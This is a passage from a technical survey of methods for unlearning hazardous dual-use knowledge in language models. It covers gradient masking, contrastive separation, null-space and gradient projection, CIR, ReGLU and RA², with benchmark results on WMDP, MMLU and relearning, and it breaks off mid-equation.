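The labels do not have to be perfect. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories with some parameters reserved for Spanish, then switched the masking off and measured the gradients. The gradients from Spanish stories were still mainly in the reserved parameters. Because of this effect, called absorption, what a model learns from a biology passage in a medical article may also end up mostly in the reserved parameters.

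### Grading the separation

Wybitul and colleagues trained six models, one at each level $p$ of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They trained each model normally for the first $(100-p)\%$ of its steps and with masking for the last $p\%$. They put the masked steps last because scattering them through training would have let absorption separate biology strongly even at low levels.

They checked the separation with the variance entanglement score, maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance, using averaged final-layer activations. By all three measures, biology moved further from both the retain and the adjacent domains as $p$ rose. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, dividing the models into a less separated group of three ($p \le 40\%$) and a more separated group of three ($p \ge 60\%$).

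The learning rate may partly explain the jump. It rose for 1,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve, so late steps changed the model much less than early ones. If it fell to zero, the last 20% of steps accounted for about 2% of the learning rate summed over training, the last 40% for 12%, and the last 60% for 35%. The models at 20% and 40% therefore received much weaker treatment than one would expect from their labels.

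As a control, Wybitul and colleagues measured the distance between the retain and adjacent domains, which the training treated alike. This distance also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much as the distance between biology and the retain domain. They suspect absorption caused the growth, since articles on medicine and chemistry contain unlabelled biology. The control makes it unlikely that masking simply spreads all subjects apart, but it does not rule out some general spreading.

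### What removal cost

They then applied the same three unlearning methods to every model, without giving the methods any information about the reserved parameters:

- Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology while lowering it on the retain set. It concentrates on the tokens the model predicts most confidently.
- Weight divergence regularisation never uses biology text. It pushes the parameters away from their original values while training on the retain set, so the model loses whatever that training does not protect.
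- RMU acts here on the activations at layer 7, and changes only the hidden-unit weights in layers 5 to 7.

None of the methods used adjacent text for training. The comparison below is at the point where loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which makes perplexity about 1.5 times as high. Each increase in loss is relative to the model's own starting value, and the ratios compare the most separated models with the one without masking.

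| Method | Cost on retain text | Cost on adjacent text |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower | Same ordering, small differences |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear ordering |

Weighted gradient ascent gives the clearest result. The model without masking had the largest drop in performance on the retain set at every level of forgetting, and the six models fell into the same two groups as in the measurements of separation. Under weight divergence regularisation, the average drops followed the expected order, but the differences were small and the standard errors overlapped.

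One exception occurred with RMU, where the model at 20% did about as well as the most separated models even though its biology was still in the less separated group. RMU also damaged retained knowledge only about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularisation did. The choice of method therefore mattered much more than the separation, and a fourfold reduction in RMU's already tiny damage may have little practical value.

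The fourfold reduction in damage to adjacent text under weighted gradient ascent is encouraging for dual-use subjects, because the method did nothing to protect the adjacent articles. For RMU, Wybitul and colleagues think the damage was too small to reveal an ordering, so there may still be one.

### Limits of the six models

Each setting was run with five random seeds, but the seeds varied only the unlearning. Only one model was trained per level, so the results could partly reflect chance differences in training. If masking had no effect, the three most separated models would still all outperform the other three by chance 1 time in 20. The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all started from the same six models.

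The masking may also have changed more than the entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. It probably weakened the models' knowledge of biology. Before deleting anything, Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained with full masking had about the same loss on biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. Measuring each rise in loss from the model's own starting loss adjusts for this difference, but a given rise may be easier or harder to produce when the model knows less to begin with. This problem is probably smaller for the models at 60% and 80%, which had some ordinary training on biology first.

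By design, masking also concentrates biology in a few parameters, so the gradients from biology text probably fall mostly on those parameters. Unlearning could then do less damage because the two subjects share fewer weights, regardless of how much their activations overlap. The result is therefore stronger evidence that entanglement in general has a causal role than that any one of the kinds distinguished earlier does.

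It is even weaker evidence about principal angles, which Wybitul and colleagues did not measure. Their three measures respond mainly to differences in means, so activations on biology text could still vary along the same directions as activations on other text. Reserving parameters does not prevent this, because the reserved part of one layer can write along at most 96 of the 1,024 directions in activation space, but the reserved parts of all 16 layers together could cover the whole space. The measurements also come from the final layer, while RMU works at layer 7.

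The models are tiny by current standards, and it is unclear how much text they were trained on. At the listed batch size of 16, the 9,689 training steps would cover only about 160 million of Wikipedia's 3.7 billion tokens, although 16 may be the batch size per processor. The forget domain was ordinary biology, and most of the retain domain was unrelated to it. Separating the weaponisation of viruses from ordinary virology would be much harder, because the labels would have to divide a single subject and sometimes a single article.

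### Reshaping a model before unlearning

Most developers who want to remove knowledge already have a trained model. Tang and Khanna designed CLReg for this case. It adds a training objective that pushes forget-set activations away from retain-set activations, and it works alongside existing unlearning methods.

For each question in the forget set, let $a$ be the model's averaged activation on the question, $p$ its activation on a paraphrase, and $n$ its activation on a text from the retain set, all scaled to length 1. One version of the loss is

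$$\ell = -2\tau\,\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\tau}\right), \qquad m = a\cdot p - a\cdot n ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ is a positive setting. A small step that lowers this loss moves $a$ in the direction $p - n$, towards the paraphrase and away from the retained text. The size of the step is proportional to $\sigma(-m/\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $a\cdot p = 0.9$, this factor is 0.45 when $a\cdot n = 0.8$ but only 0.14 when $a$ and $n$ are at right angles, so the push weakens as the two separate.

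In practice, each question is compared with 32 retained texts at once, and a training step could move it closer to their weighted average if the paraphrase lies in that direction. Tang and Khanna found that the condition for moving away from the average held in 94% of the 17,728 updates they checked during training.

The first experiments applied CLReg and an unlearning method at the same time. With Llama-3.1-8B on the benchmark of 200 invented authors, adding CLReg lowered the variance entanglement score from 22.3 to 17.3 for NPO and from 20.2 to 5.9 for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. On news articles, it lowered the score for SimNPO from 92.2 to 11.1.

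On the invented authors, CLReg with SimNPO improved both forgetting and the model's usefulness on other questions. On news, it greatly improved forgetting, but the model's knowledge of retained articles fell from 0.478 to 0.424, measured by word overlap with the correct answers. Lower entanglement therefore did not always mean less collateral damage, although the model had also forgotten far more in the news test.

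### Separation first, unlearning second

These joint runs can't show whether the separation helped or the model benefited from an extra training signal. Tang and Khanna therefore split training into two stages. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for five epochs (passes through the training data) with CLReg and the retain objective but no forgetting objective. They then dropped CLReg and ran an unmodified unlearning method for ten epochs. For comparison, they ran the same method on the original model for ten epochs, and for fifteen to match the total amount of training.

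The table gives their combined score for forgetting and usefulness, from 0 to 1.

| Unlearning method | 10 epochs | 15 epochs | 5 epochs of separation, then 10 of unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.771 |
| NPO | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.704 |

Longer training alone accounts for a little more than half of SimNPO's improvement and almost none of NPO's. The remaining gains, 0.037 for SimNPO and 0.050 for NPO, are much larger than the variation between three SimNPO runs with different seeds, which scored between 0.688 and 0.692.

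But the first stage had already made the model forget much of the target knowledge. Extraction strength, which is high when the model can complete an answer after seeing only a little of it, fell from 0.890 to 0.434 before unlearning began, while usefulness fell only from 0.666 to 0.637. The higher final score could come from this earlier forgetting, from easier unlearning after separation, or from both. Because the score combines forgetting with usefulness, it also doesn't show how much collateral damage the separation prevented.

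### Relearning

If separation only hid the knowledge, a little further training should bring it back. Tang and Khanna tested this by training each unlearned model on 40 of the 400 forget-set questions for 64 steps. They scored recovery from 0 (the unlearned model) to 1 (the model before unlearning) and averaged the score over the test.

A model unlearned with SimNPO alone regained 53% of what it had lost within 32 steps. Over three seeds, adding CLReg lowered average recovery from 0.33 to 0.23 for SimNPO and from 0.38 to 0.13 for GradDiff, a gradient-ascent method. Models unlearned with NPO barely relearned with or without CLReg, at 0.08 and 0.07.

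Tang and Khanna note that the recovery curves with and without CLReg converge within 64 steps. The average does not show this convergence because it weights all eight measurements equally, and five of them fall within the first eight steps. CLReg slows relearning but does not prevent it, so some of the knowledge probably remains in the model.

At the default strength, CLReg made SimNPO's answers to forget-set questions repetitive and often incoherent. At 30% of that strength, the answers were slightly more coherent than those from SimNPO alone, and most of the improvement in the combined score remained. Average recovery was even lower, at 0.21, so the resistance to relearning does not depend on incoherent answers.

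Most of these tests used invented authors, whom the models had learned about in a short round of fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) argues that such facts are often isolated from the rest of a model's knowledge and may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Tang and Khanna ran one test on hazardous knowledge, using WMDP's cybersecurity questions and the model Zephyr-7B. CLReg raised the combined score for all five unlearning methods tested. MMLU accuracy rose by 4.4 points with GradDiff but changed by less than 2 points in either direction with the others. This is only modest evidence that separation protects benign knowledge when the target is dangerous.

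### What the two designs establish about cause

The designs have different weaknesses. Selective gradient masking changes how a model learns from the start, while CLReg briefly retrains a finished model. Masking gathers knowledge into reserved parameters and CLReg has none, so the benefit probably does not depend on reserving parameters. In both cases the researchers kept the data and unlearning methods fixed, which avoids the main problem with comparing different forget sets.

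Weaker knowledge of the target could still explain both results, since Zhao and colleagues found that most methods work better on images the model has barely memorised. Full masking makes a model learn biology poorly, and the first stage of CLReg already removes part of what it separates.

A third comparison, from Liang and Li's *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), avoids the problem. They applied the same unlearning methods to an image classifier saved before and after grokking, a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. The later version was more accurate on the forget set (100% compared with 86%), and its gradients on the forget and retain sets were much less alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.43 instead of 0.999. The table shows how far accuracy fell when they removed 15% of the images in two classes.

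| Fall in accuracy (points), before / after grokking | Forget set | Retain set | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10.8 / 29.1 | 4.0 / 19.0 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| SCRUB | 0.9 / 20.5 | 0.7 / 10.3 | 0.7 / −1.2 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 29.0 / 52.9 | 17.4 / 15.7 | 4.9 / 4.7 |
| Fisher forgetting (adds noise to important weights) | 2.7 / 19.6 | 2.1 / 0.6 | 2.0 / −0.2 |

With all four methods, the later version forgot more than the earlier one and lost no more accuracy on new images, but with two of them it lost much more accuracy on the retain set. Some of that loss may only be lost memorisation, since the later version had started at 100% there too. It had also trained far longer and classified new images better, so it differed in more than its gradients.

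Together, the three comparisons support the claim that separating two bodies of knowledge makes it easier to remove one of them. They do not show how much of this effect comes from separation in activations, gradients or weights, and none of them tests whether the overlap score predicts the size of the effect. A better experiment would compare models with equal knowledge of the target but different principal angles, using dangerous and ordinary virology as the two subjects.

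## Removal restricted to directions that benign knowledge does not use

If hazardous knowledge lies outside the directions that benign knowledge uses, removing only what lies in those outside directions should be effective and harmless. Several unlearning methods rest on this idea, so their results test it. Projecting edits away from benign activations left hazardous knowledge almost intact in three of four small models, and removed both hazardous and general knowledge in the fourth. Methods that avoid whatever the hazardous texts have in common brought accuracy on hazardous questions down to about the level of guessing, with almost no loss on MMLU. But an MMLU average is a poor measure of adjacent knowledge such as ordinary virology.

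### Null-space projection

A layer multiplies each incoming activation $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If unlearning changes the matrix to $W + \Delta W$, the output changes by $\Delta W x$. To protect benign text, let the columns of $Q_B$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the benign subspace, and put a projector in front of the change:

$$P_\perp = I - Q_B Q_B^{\top}, \qquad W' = W + \Delta W P_\perp .$$

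Any activation inside the benign subspace has the form $x = Q_B c$. Since $Q_B^{\top}Q_B = I$,

$$P_\perp Q_B c = Q_B c - Q_B (Q_B^{\top} Q_B)\, c = 0 ,$$

so the output stays the same whatever $\Delta W$ is. The inputs that a matrix sends to zero form its null space, which gives the method its name. Unlike an intersection operator, the projector protects every benign direction, so it does not need the hazardous and benign subspaces to meet exactly.

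Real benign activations also have a small part $x_\perp$ outside the subspace, so the edit changes their outputs by $\Delta W x_\perp$. If the subspace comes from the second-moment matrix with an energy threshold of 0.95, $x_\perp$ holds at most 5% of the activations' average squared length. (The covariance matrix would be wrong here because $W$ acts on the whole activation, including its mean.) The threshold does not limit $\Delta W$, so a large enough edit can still do damage through $x_\perp$.

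The edit can affect hazardous activations only through their component outside the benign subspace. For a hazardous direction at an angle $\theta$ to that subspace, this component has length $\sin\theta$. A suitable $\Delta W$ can still cancel the layer's entire response to the direction, but it has to amplify the component by $1/\sin\theta$, which is 1.2 at 60 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees. This also amplifies any benign activity that remains outside the benign subspace. At 0 degrees, no edit of this form affects the hazardous direction.

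### Orthogonality to retain gradients

*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) applies the same idea to gradients. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss $\ell_i$ on retain example $i$, let $T$ be the subspace that these gradients span, and let $\Delta$ be a small change to the model's weights. To first order, the loss on example $i$ changes by $g_i \cdot \Delta$. The paper's main result is that $\Delta$ leaves the loss on every retain example unchanged to first order if and only if $\Delta$ is orthogonal to $T$.

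The proof takes two steps. If $\Delta$ is orthogonal to $T$, then $g_i\cdot\Delta = 0$ for every $i$, because each $g_i$ lies in $T$. Conversely, suppose $g_i\cdot\Delta = 0$ for every $i$. Any vector in $T$ is a combination $v = \sum_i a_i g_i$, so

$$v\cdot\Delta = \sum_i a_i\,(g_i\cdot\Delta) = 0 ,$$

and $\Delta$ is orthogonal to all of $T$.

The second step needs the loss on every retain example to stay constant, not just the total. If two retain examples have gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the update $(0,1)$ leaves their total loss unchanged but raises the first loss and lowers the second.

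Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training, rescales each parameter's gradient by a different factor, so a gradient orthogonal to $T$ generally produces a step that is not orthogonal to $T$. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure angles in a rescaled geometry. They give two formulas for the rescaling, but even if momentum is ignored, only one of them makes Adam's step orthogonal to $T$.

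The guarantee also weakens over many steps, because the retain gradients change as the weights move. If $L$ limits how fast a retain gradient can change, a step $\Delta$ orthogonal to that gradient can raise the retain loss by up to $\tfrac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$. Suppose the retain loss is $x^2+y^2$ and the model starts at $(1,0)$, where the loss is 1. The gradient points along the $x$-axis, so the safe direction is vertical. Ten steps of 0.1, each at right angles to the latest gradient, raise the loss to 1.1. Moving the same total distance in the original safe direction leads to $(1,1)$, where the loss is 2. In general, covering a distance $D$ in $n$ equal steps can raise the loss by up to $LD^2/(2n)$ when recomputing the gradients at each step, compared with $LD^2/2$ when using only the original ones.

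In practice, Zhou and colleagues protect only a few gradient directions per weight matrix, which they estimate from small batches of retain text. They also let through part of the forget gradient when it opposes the retain gradient, arguing that this lowers the retain loss. Under their sign convention, it would raise the loss, because the update moves against the gradient. The experiments therefore test the theorem only loosely.

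They added the projection to eight unlearning methods, with three sizes of Llama model and three sizes of forget set from the benchmark of invented authors. The model kept more of the facts it was supposed to keep in 66 of the 72 combinations. Forgetting improved in 38 combinations and got worse in 21. The number of protected directions hardly mattered in the one model where they varied it. Extraction strength on the forget set fell from 0.28 to 0.12 whether they protected one direction per matrix or 32, and usefulness barely changed. This makes it hard to attribute the results to the protected directions covering the retain gradients, and the theorem doesn't imply that forgetting should improve.

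Their test on hazardous knowledge used Zephyr-7B, which started at 44.5% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and 58.5% on MMLU.

| Unlearning method | WMDP cybersecurity (%), without → with projection | MMLU (%), without → with projection |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 24.2 → 23.8 | 47.7 → 49.4 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 24.6 → 38.2 | 25.5 → 55.0 |
| NPO | 34.6 → 36.7 | 54.2 → 55.2 |
| UNDIAL | 38.3 → 37.9 | 56.0 → 56.1 |
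| SimNPO | 41.9 → 41.8 | 56.6 → 56.6 |

Weighted gradient ascent alone had ruined the model. Adding the projection restored most of its general knowledge, but also most of its hazardous knowledge. GradDiff with the projection removed the hazardous knowledge but still lowered the MMLU score by 9 points. No method reached both a cybersecurity score near guessing and an MMLU score near the original, the combination one would hope for if the two kinds of knowledge had separate gradients.

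### Projection away from matched benign queries

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) argues that the protected subspace should come from benign text close to the hazard, because general web text may miss the knowledge most at risk. Ronchetti used 2,076 benign queries from ConceptGuard and kept 519 benign–hazardous pairs for testing. The text to forget was 800 passages from WMDP's cybersecurity corpus. The benign queries are less close to this text than they may seem, because they are counterparts of ConceptGuard's harmful queries, which cover many subjects besides computer security.

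Protecting too many directions might leave none to edit, so Ronchetti first measured the size of the benign subspace in four open models. The table gives results at 50%, 62.5% and 75% of the way through each network.

| Model (dimensions) | Directions holding 95% of benign energy: 10 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | Dimensions left free at a 99% threshold, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
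| Gemma-3-4B (2,560) | 26 / 63 / 86 | 45 / 166 / 287 | 61 / 243 / 468 | 73 / 60 / 50% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (2,560) | 113 / 108 / 111 | 442 / 391 / 429 | 723 / 620 / 723 | 37 / 43 / 39% |
| SmolLM3-3B (2,048) | 119 / 119 / 123 | 496 / 483 / 502 | 810 / 791 / 825 | 27 / 28 / 27% |
| Granite-4.2-3B (2,560) | 121 / 113 / 105 | 511 / 469 / 393 | 867 / 801 / 639 | 33 / 35 / 40% |

On average, the benign subspace at the 95% threshold took up 4.0% of the dimensions with 10 queries, 16.0% with 100 and 26.6% with 500. It grew more slowly than the number of queries but was still growing at 500. Gemma's subspace halfway through the network is unusually small, with five directions holding 90% of the energy. A large shared mean or a few oversized coordinates could produce this.

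Ronchetti instead edited the matrices that process the output of the attention heads. A benign subspace built from 100 queries shrank from 11.7% of the dimensions in the first quarter of layers to 8.0% in the last, so he edited the last quarter, where 92% was free. The edits protected a larger subspace built from all 2,076 queries, which presumably left less room. Averaged over all layers, a subspace built from activations took up 9.5% of the dimensions, compared with 16.2% for one built from gradients.

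The 92% of dimensions outside the benign subspace are free, but they may hold little of the hazardous knowledge. They hold only 5% of the benign energy. If hazardous text used the same directions in the same proportions as benign text, 92% of dimensions would still be free, but they would hold only 5% of the hazardous energy. Ronchetti does not report the share of hazardous energy outside the benign subspace, which would be more relevant.

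He tried two kinds of edit. The first adds a low-rank matrix behind the projector and trains it by gradient ascent on the forget text. The second needs no training. If $P_F$ is the projector onto the main directions of the hazardous activations, it sets

$$W' = W - W P_F P_\perp .$$

For a single hazardous direction at an angle $\theta$ to the benign subspace, this formula removes a fraction $\sin^2\theta$ of the layer's response, which is 75% at 60 degrees but only 3% at 10 degrees. Unlike the formula, the trained edit can compensate for a small angle by growing larger.

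The next table gives the results with a 95% energy threshold. The first number after each arrow is for the trained edit, and the second is for the formula.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | Hazardous queries the model complied with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 / 48.2 | 73.9 → 72.9 / 73.2 | 22.5 → 3.9 / 22.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 / 39.1 | 57.1 → 56.3 / 54.6 | 30.6 → 23.3 / 40.9 |
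| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 → 42.1 / 41.6 | 58.0 → 58.2 / 57.3 | 98.8 → 99.6 / 99.6 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 / 31.5 | 52.4 → 32.3 / 41.1 | 78.0 → 66.9 / 73.2 |

The trained edit made Qwen refuse nearly all hazardous queries, but it could still answer almost as many WMDP questions as before. SmolLM, which hardly ever refused before the edit, did not start refusing. Ronchetti concludes that the edit mainly pushes a model towards refusals it already tends to give, without erasing the facts.

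Granite is the only model that lost much hazardous knowledge, and it lost general knowledge at the same rate. The trained edit removed about three quarters of its accuracy above guessing on both WMDP and MMLU. Raising the threshold to 99%, which protects more benign directions, partly restored both scores, to 33.3% on WMDP and 43.3% on MMLU. Ponkshe and colleagues had similarly found that filtering training updates reduced usefulness and harmfulness together.

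Ronchetti also reports benign "accuracy" of at least 99.6% for every model at the 95% threshold. This is the share of held-out benign queries that the model complied with, whether or not its answers were correct. Granite scored 99.8% after the edit that lowered its MMLU score by 20 points, so the measure can miss very large losses.

As a control, he trained Qwen the same way without the projector. The unprotected model lost no benign compliance either, so this measure provides no evidence that the projector protected anything. The paper doesn't include an MMLU score for the control, which might have revealed a difference.

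Relearning was meant to test how deep the removal went, but the protected models had barely lost any WMDP accuracy. Their scores had fallen from 49.4% to 48.2% and 48.4%, a difference of 20 to 24 questions out of 1,987, which Ronchetti acknowledges is a narrow margin. They regained no accuracy during relearning, while the unprotected model soon recovered more than half of its loss. Because the protected models still had nearly all of their hazardous knowledge, their results cannot show whether removed knowledge would return.

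### Leaving out what hazardous texts have in common

When Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, unlearned the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the model's recall of Madrid as the capital of Spain suffered 84% as much. The form of a weight update explains why. For a single token, gradient descent changes $W$ in proportion to $\delta x^{\top}$, where $x$ is the incoming activation and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The inner product of the updates for two facts is

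$$\langle \delta x^{\top},\, \delta' x'^{\top}\rangle = (\delta\cdot\delta')\,(x\cdot x') .$$

Two facts interfere when both their activations and their gradients are similar. Sentences about different capitals share the same grammar, use the concept of a capital, and need a city name next, so their activations are mostly the same.

Their method, CIR, removes these shared parts from $x$ and $\delta$ before forming the update. It computes the mean and main directions of each over many texts, and projects out 24 activation directions and 36 gradient directions. Sondej and Yang first tried blocking individual weights that a similar fact also used. In the capitals example, the damage to another fact was still 33% as large as the intended effect on a paraphrase. Blocking whole rows and columns of the matrix, which amounts to removing coordinates from $x$ and $\delta$, reduced this to 5%. CIR projects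 out directions rather than single coordinates because superposition spreads each feature over many coordinates.

CIR worked best when Sondej and Yang took the shared directions from the hazardous text itself. This assumes that whatever recurs across hazardous passages is general, such as grammar or basic biology. If the passages also shared a direction specific to weapons, CIR would protect that direction too.

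In tests on hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B, they report that the drop in accuracy remaining after relearning was over 30 times as large with CIR as with the best competing method, Circuit Breakers, which pushes activations away from their original values. CIR also did about a thirtieth as much damage to the model's performance on general text. They stopped CIR once the loss on Wikipedia articles had risen by 0.1%, but let the competing methods raise it by 3%, because at 0.1% none of them had lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

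Sondej and Yang also found a connection between collateral damage and how well forgetting survives relearning. Across 50 runs, most of the forgetting that occurred before the retain loss had risen by 0.1% survived relearning, while most later forgetting did not. They suggest that damage to shared representations produces only shallow forgetting, because almost any further text on the subject can repair it. If so, clean removal and lasting removal both depend on finding directions specific to the hazardous knowledge.

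*RepSelect* (2026) replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. It finds the leading directions of the weight gradient on the forget set and divides the component along each direction by that direction's singular value, so the largest components shrink the most. Tracking activations separately gave no benefit in the paper's experiments, since the weight gradient already contains much of the same information.

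Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a mathematical account of why changes to shared directions are easy to reverse. In a simplified linear model of training, the fraction of a change that $t$ steps of relearning undo along direction $k$ is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, t},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If relearning has undone 90% of the change along one direction, it has undone only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary unlearning mostly changed the high-variance directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes.

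They therefore propose minor component unlearning, which removes the mean and the leading directions of the forget-set activations before calculating the unlearning loss. CIR changes the update after the loss is calculated, so the two methods can be combined. The results in the table use a base loss that pushes the outputs of the hidden-unit blocks to be orthogonal to their original values. The second accuracy in each pair was measured after relearning.

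| Method | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | Biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 65.1 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| Base loss | 27.3 → 55.8 | 61.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 58.7 |
| With minor components only | 26.0 → 52.0 | 60.4 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 60.3 |
| With CIR only | 20.2 → 37.2 | 65.0 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 64.8 |
| With both | 25.9 → 31.6 | 64.7 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.5 |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. With both techniques, accuracy on hazardous questions is close to chance, the MMLU score falls by less than a point, and little of the hazardous knowledge returns. Of the methods here, this combination comes closest to passing the test.

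A control experiment on cybersecurity supports the explanation in terms of leading directions. Xiao, Xu and colleagues removed the top 32 directions, 32 from further down the list, or 32 random ones. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6% respectively, so the benefit depends on which directions are removed.

Benign text may still use a direction that is minor in hazardous text. For example, a passage on weapons might barely activate a direction that matters a great deal for ordinary immunology. Xiao, Xu and colleagues checked general ability with the loss on Wikipedia articles and the overall MMLU score, which had hidden RMU's losses in virology. For CIR, Sondej and Yang built the forget set by writing three simple sentences about each of a few hundred WMDP questions. They were therefore removing a list of facts, which may have been easier than removing a subject.

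### Directions strong in hazardous text and weak in benign text

Comparing the two kinds of text directly avoids having to guess which directions are general. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, do this with a method called ReGLU. From the second-moment matrices $M_F$ and $M_R$ of the forget and retain activations, they form

$$M_\Delta = (1-\beta)\,M_F - \beta\, M_R$$

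and take its leading eigenvectors as the starting directions for a low-rank edit. For any unit direction $q$, the number $q^{\top}M_\Delta q$ is $(1-\beta)$ times the forget energy along $q$ minus $\beta$ times the retain energy. By a theorem of Ky Fan, the top $r$ eigenvectors give the largest total of any $r$ perpendicular directions.

The setting $\beta$ determines how strictly ReGLU avoids directions that benign text uses. Suppose one direction has a forget energy of 10 and a retain energy of 8, while another has 3 and 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, their scores are 1 and 1.5, so the direction that benign text does not use ranks higher. With $\beta = 0.3$, the scores are 4.6 and 2.1, and the shared direction ranks higher.

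On Zephyr-7B, ReGLU worked best with its avoidance of benign directions set to 0.3, where accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 44.5% to 30.1%. At 0.1 it fell only to 38.2%, so some avoidance helped. But accuracy fell only to 36.6% at 0.5 and 42.6% at 0.7. Strict avoidance prevented most of the forgetting, which suggests that much of what had to change lay along directions that benign text also uses.

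ReGLU also penalises edits whose outputs lie along the main retain directions. A benign input can still trigger the edit, but the resulting change should lie along directions that benign text rarely uses. Null-space projection instead stops benign inputs from triggering the edit.

Xiao, Mo and colleagues compared methods at settings that kept at least 95% of the original MMLU score. Adding ReGLU to GradDiff lowered biology accuracy from 58.0% to 41.8% and cybersecurity accuracy from 37.3% to 28.4%. VILA, a competing method that selects weights by their importance to the forget set, did slightly better on cybersecurity (26.9%) but worse on biology (49.3%). With ReGLU, cybersecurity accuracy was close to chance, but biology accuracy was still 17 points above it. The retain set was Wikitext, as in the original tests of RMU.

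### Benign questions in a hazardous context

Removal can also damage benign answers when the prompt mentions something hazardous. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU. The model answered "chlorophyll" when asked what pigment makes plants green, but produced gibberish when a preface about a biosafety review came before the question.

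They tested this in three ways: inserting hazard-related content into MMLU questions, placing a WMDP example before an MMLU question, and adding a short hazard-related cue. RMU-LAT in the table is RMU with adversarial training.

| Accuracy (%) | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU with inserted content | MMLU after a WMDP example | MMLU after a hazard-related cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
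| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 64.1 |
| RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 54.5 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| RMU-LAT | 31.9 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 46.9 | 48.4 |
| RA² | 31.0 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 50.6 | 53.1 |

On Zephyr-7B, RMU and RMU-LAT barely affected ordinary MMLU accuracy, but they reduced it to about the level of guessing when a WMDP example came before the question. These tests measure how a hazardous context disrupts benign answers. They don't show whether adjacent knowledge survives, because most MMLU questions have nothing to do with biology or computer security.

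RA² moves hazardous activations towards benign ones. It keeps 5,000 reference points from retain-set activations and pulls each forget-set activation towards the nearest three. A separate term keeps retain-set activations close to their original values one layer higher. RMU instead pushes hazardous activations in a random direction, which is nearly perpendicular to most benign directions. This does not guarantee a clean removal, because RMU can push the activations of a harmless question the same way if it contains hazardous words.

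Ling and colleagues tested the effect of direction by pushing activations away from the reference points instead of pulling them closer, keeping the rest of the method the same. On Zephyr-7B, the reversed version had almost the same accuracy as the normal one on WMDP biology (29.5% compared with 29.3%) and MMLU (57.1% compared with 56.6%), but much lower accuracy on MMLU questions that followed a WMDP example (24.0% compared with 43.0%). When they gradually rotated the direction from attraction to repulsion, forgetting improved and ordinary MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat, but accuracy in hazardous contexts fell sharply. Making the destination less precise, by using 512 reference points instead of 5,000, also reduced accuracy after a WMDP example, to 37.7%.

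With RA², a WMDP example still lowered Zephyr-7B's score by about 14 points and Qwen3-8B's by about 22, relative to the original models in the same test. For comparison, Ling and colleagues used a model whose developers had filtered dual-use biology out of its training data, along with an unfiltered counterpart. They plotted the models' answer probabilities on 3,000 of these questions in two dimensions, and RA² was the closest of the unlearning methods to the two reference models. The plot uses t-SNE, which can distort distances between groups, so it is weak evidence that RA² resembles a model that never learned the hazardous material.

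## Can dual-use knowledge be separated at all?

Separating dual-use knowledge can mean three things: finding different directions for the hazardous and benign parts in a given model, editing the hazardous part out of that model while keeping the rest, or training a capable model that never learns it. The third looks the most promising. Researchers have trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters that learned little about a chosen subject, with little loss elsewhere. But none of these experiments showed that a model had learned ordinary virology without the dangerous part. A capable enough model might also infer the missing facts or get them from its prompt.

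### Directions, edits and training runs

Hazardous and benign knowledge can share every direction in a layer and still be separable by an edit. Suppose a layer passes on a single number $x$, which is 2 for hazardous text and either 1 or 3 for benign text. Both kinds of text lie along the same line, so their overlap score is 1, and no cut-off on the line puts all the hazardous text on one side and all the benign text on the other. Erasing the line would erase everything. But three units in the next layer could together compute

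$$g(x) = \max(0,\,x-1) - 2\max(0,\,x-2) + \max(0,\,x-3),$$

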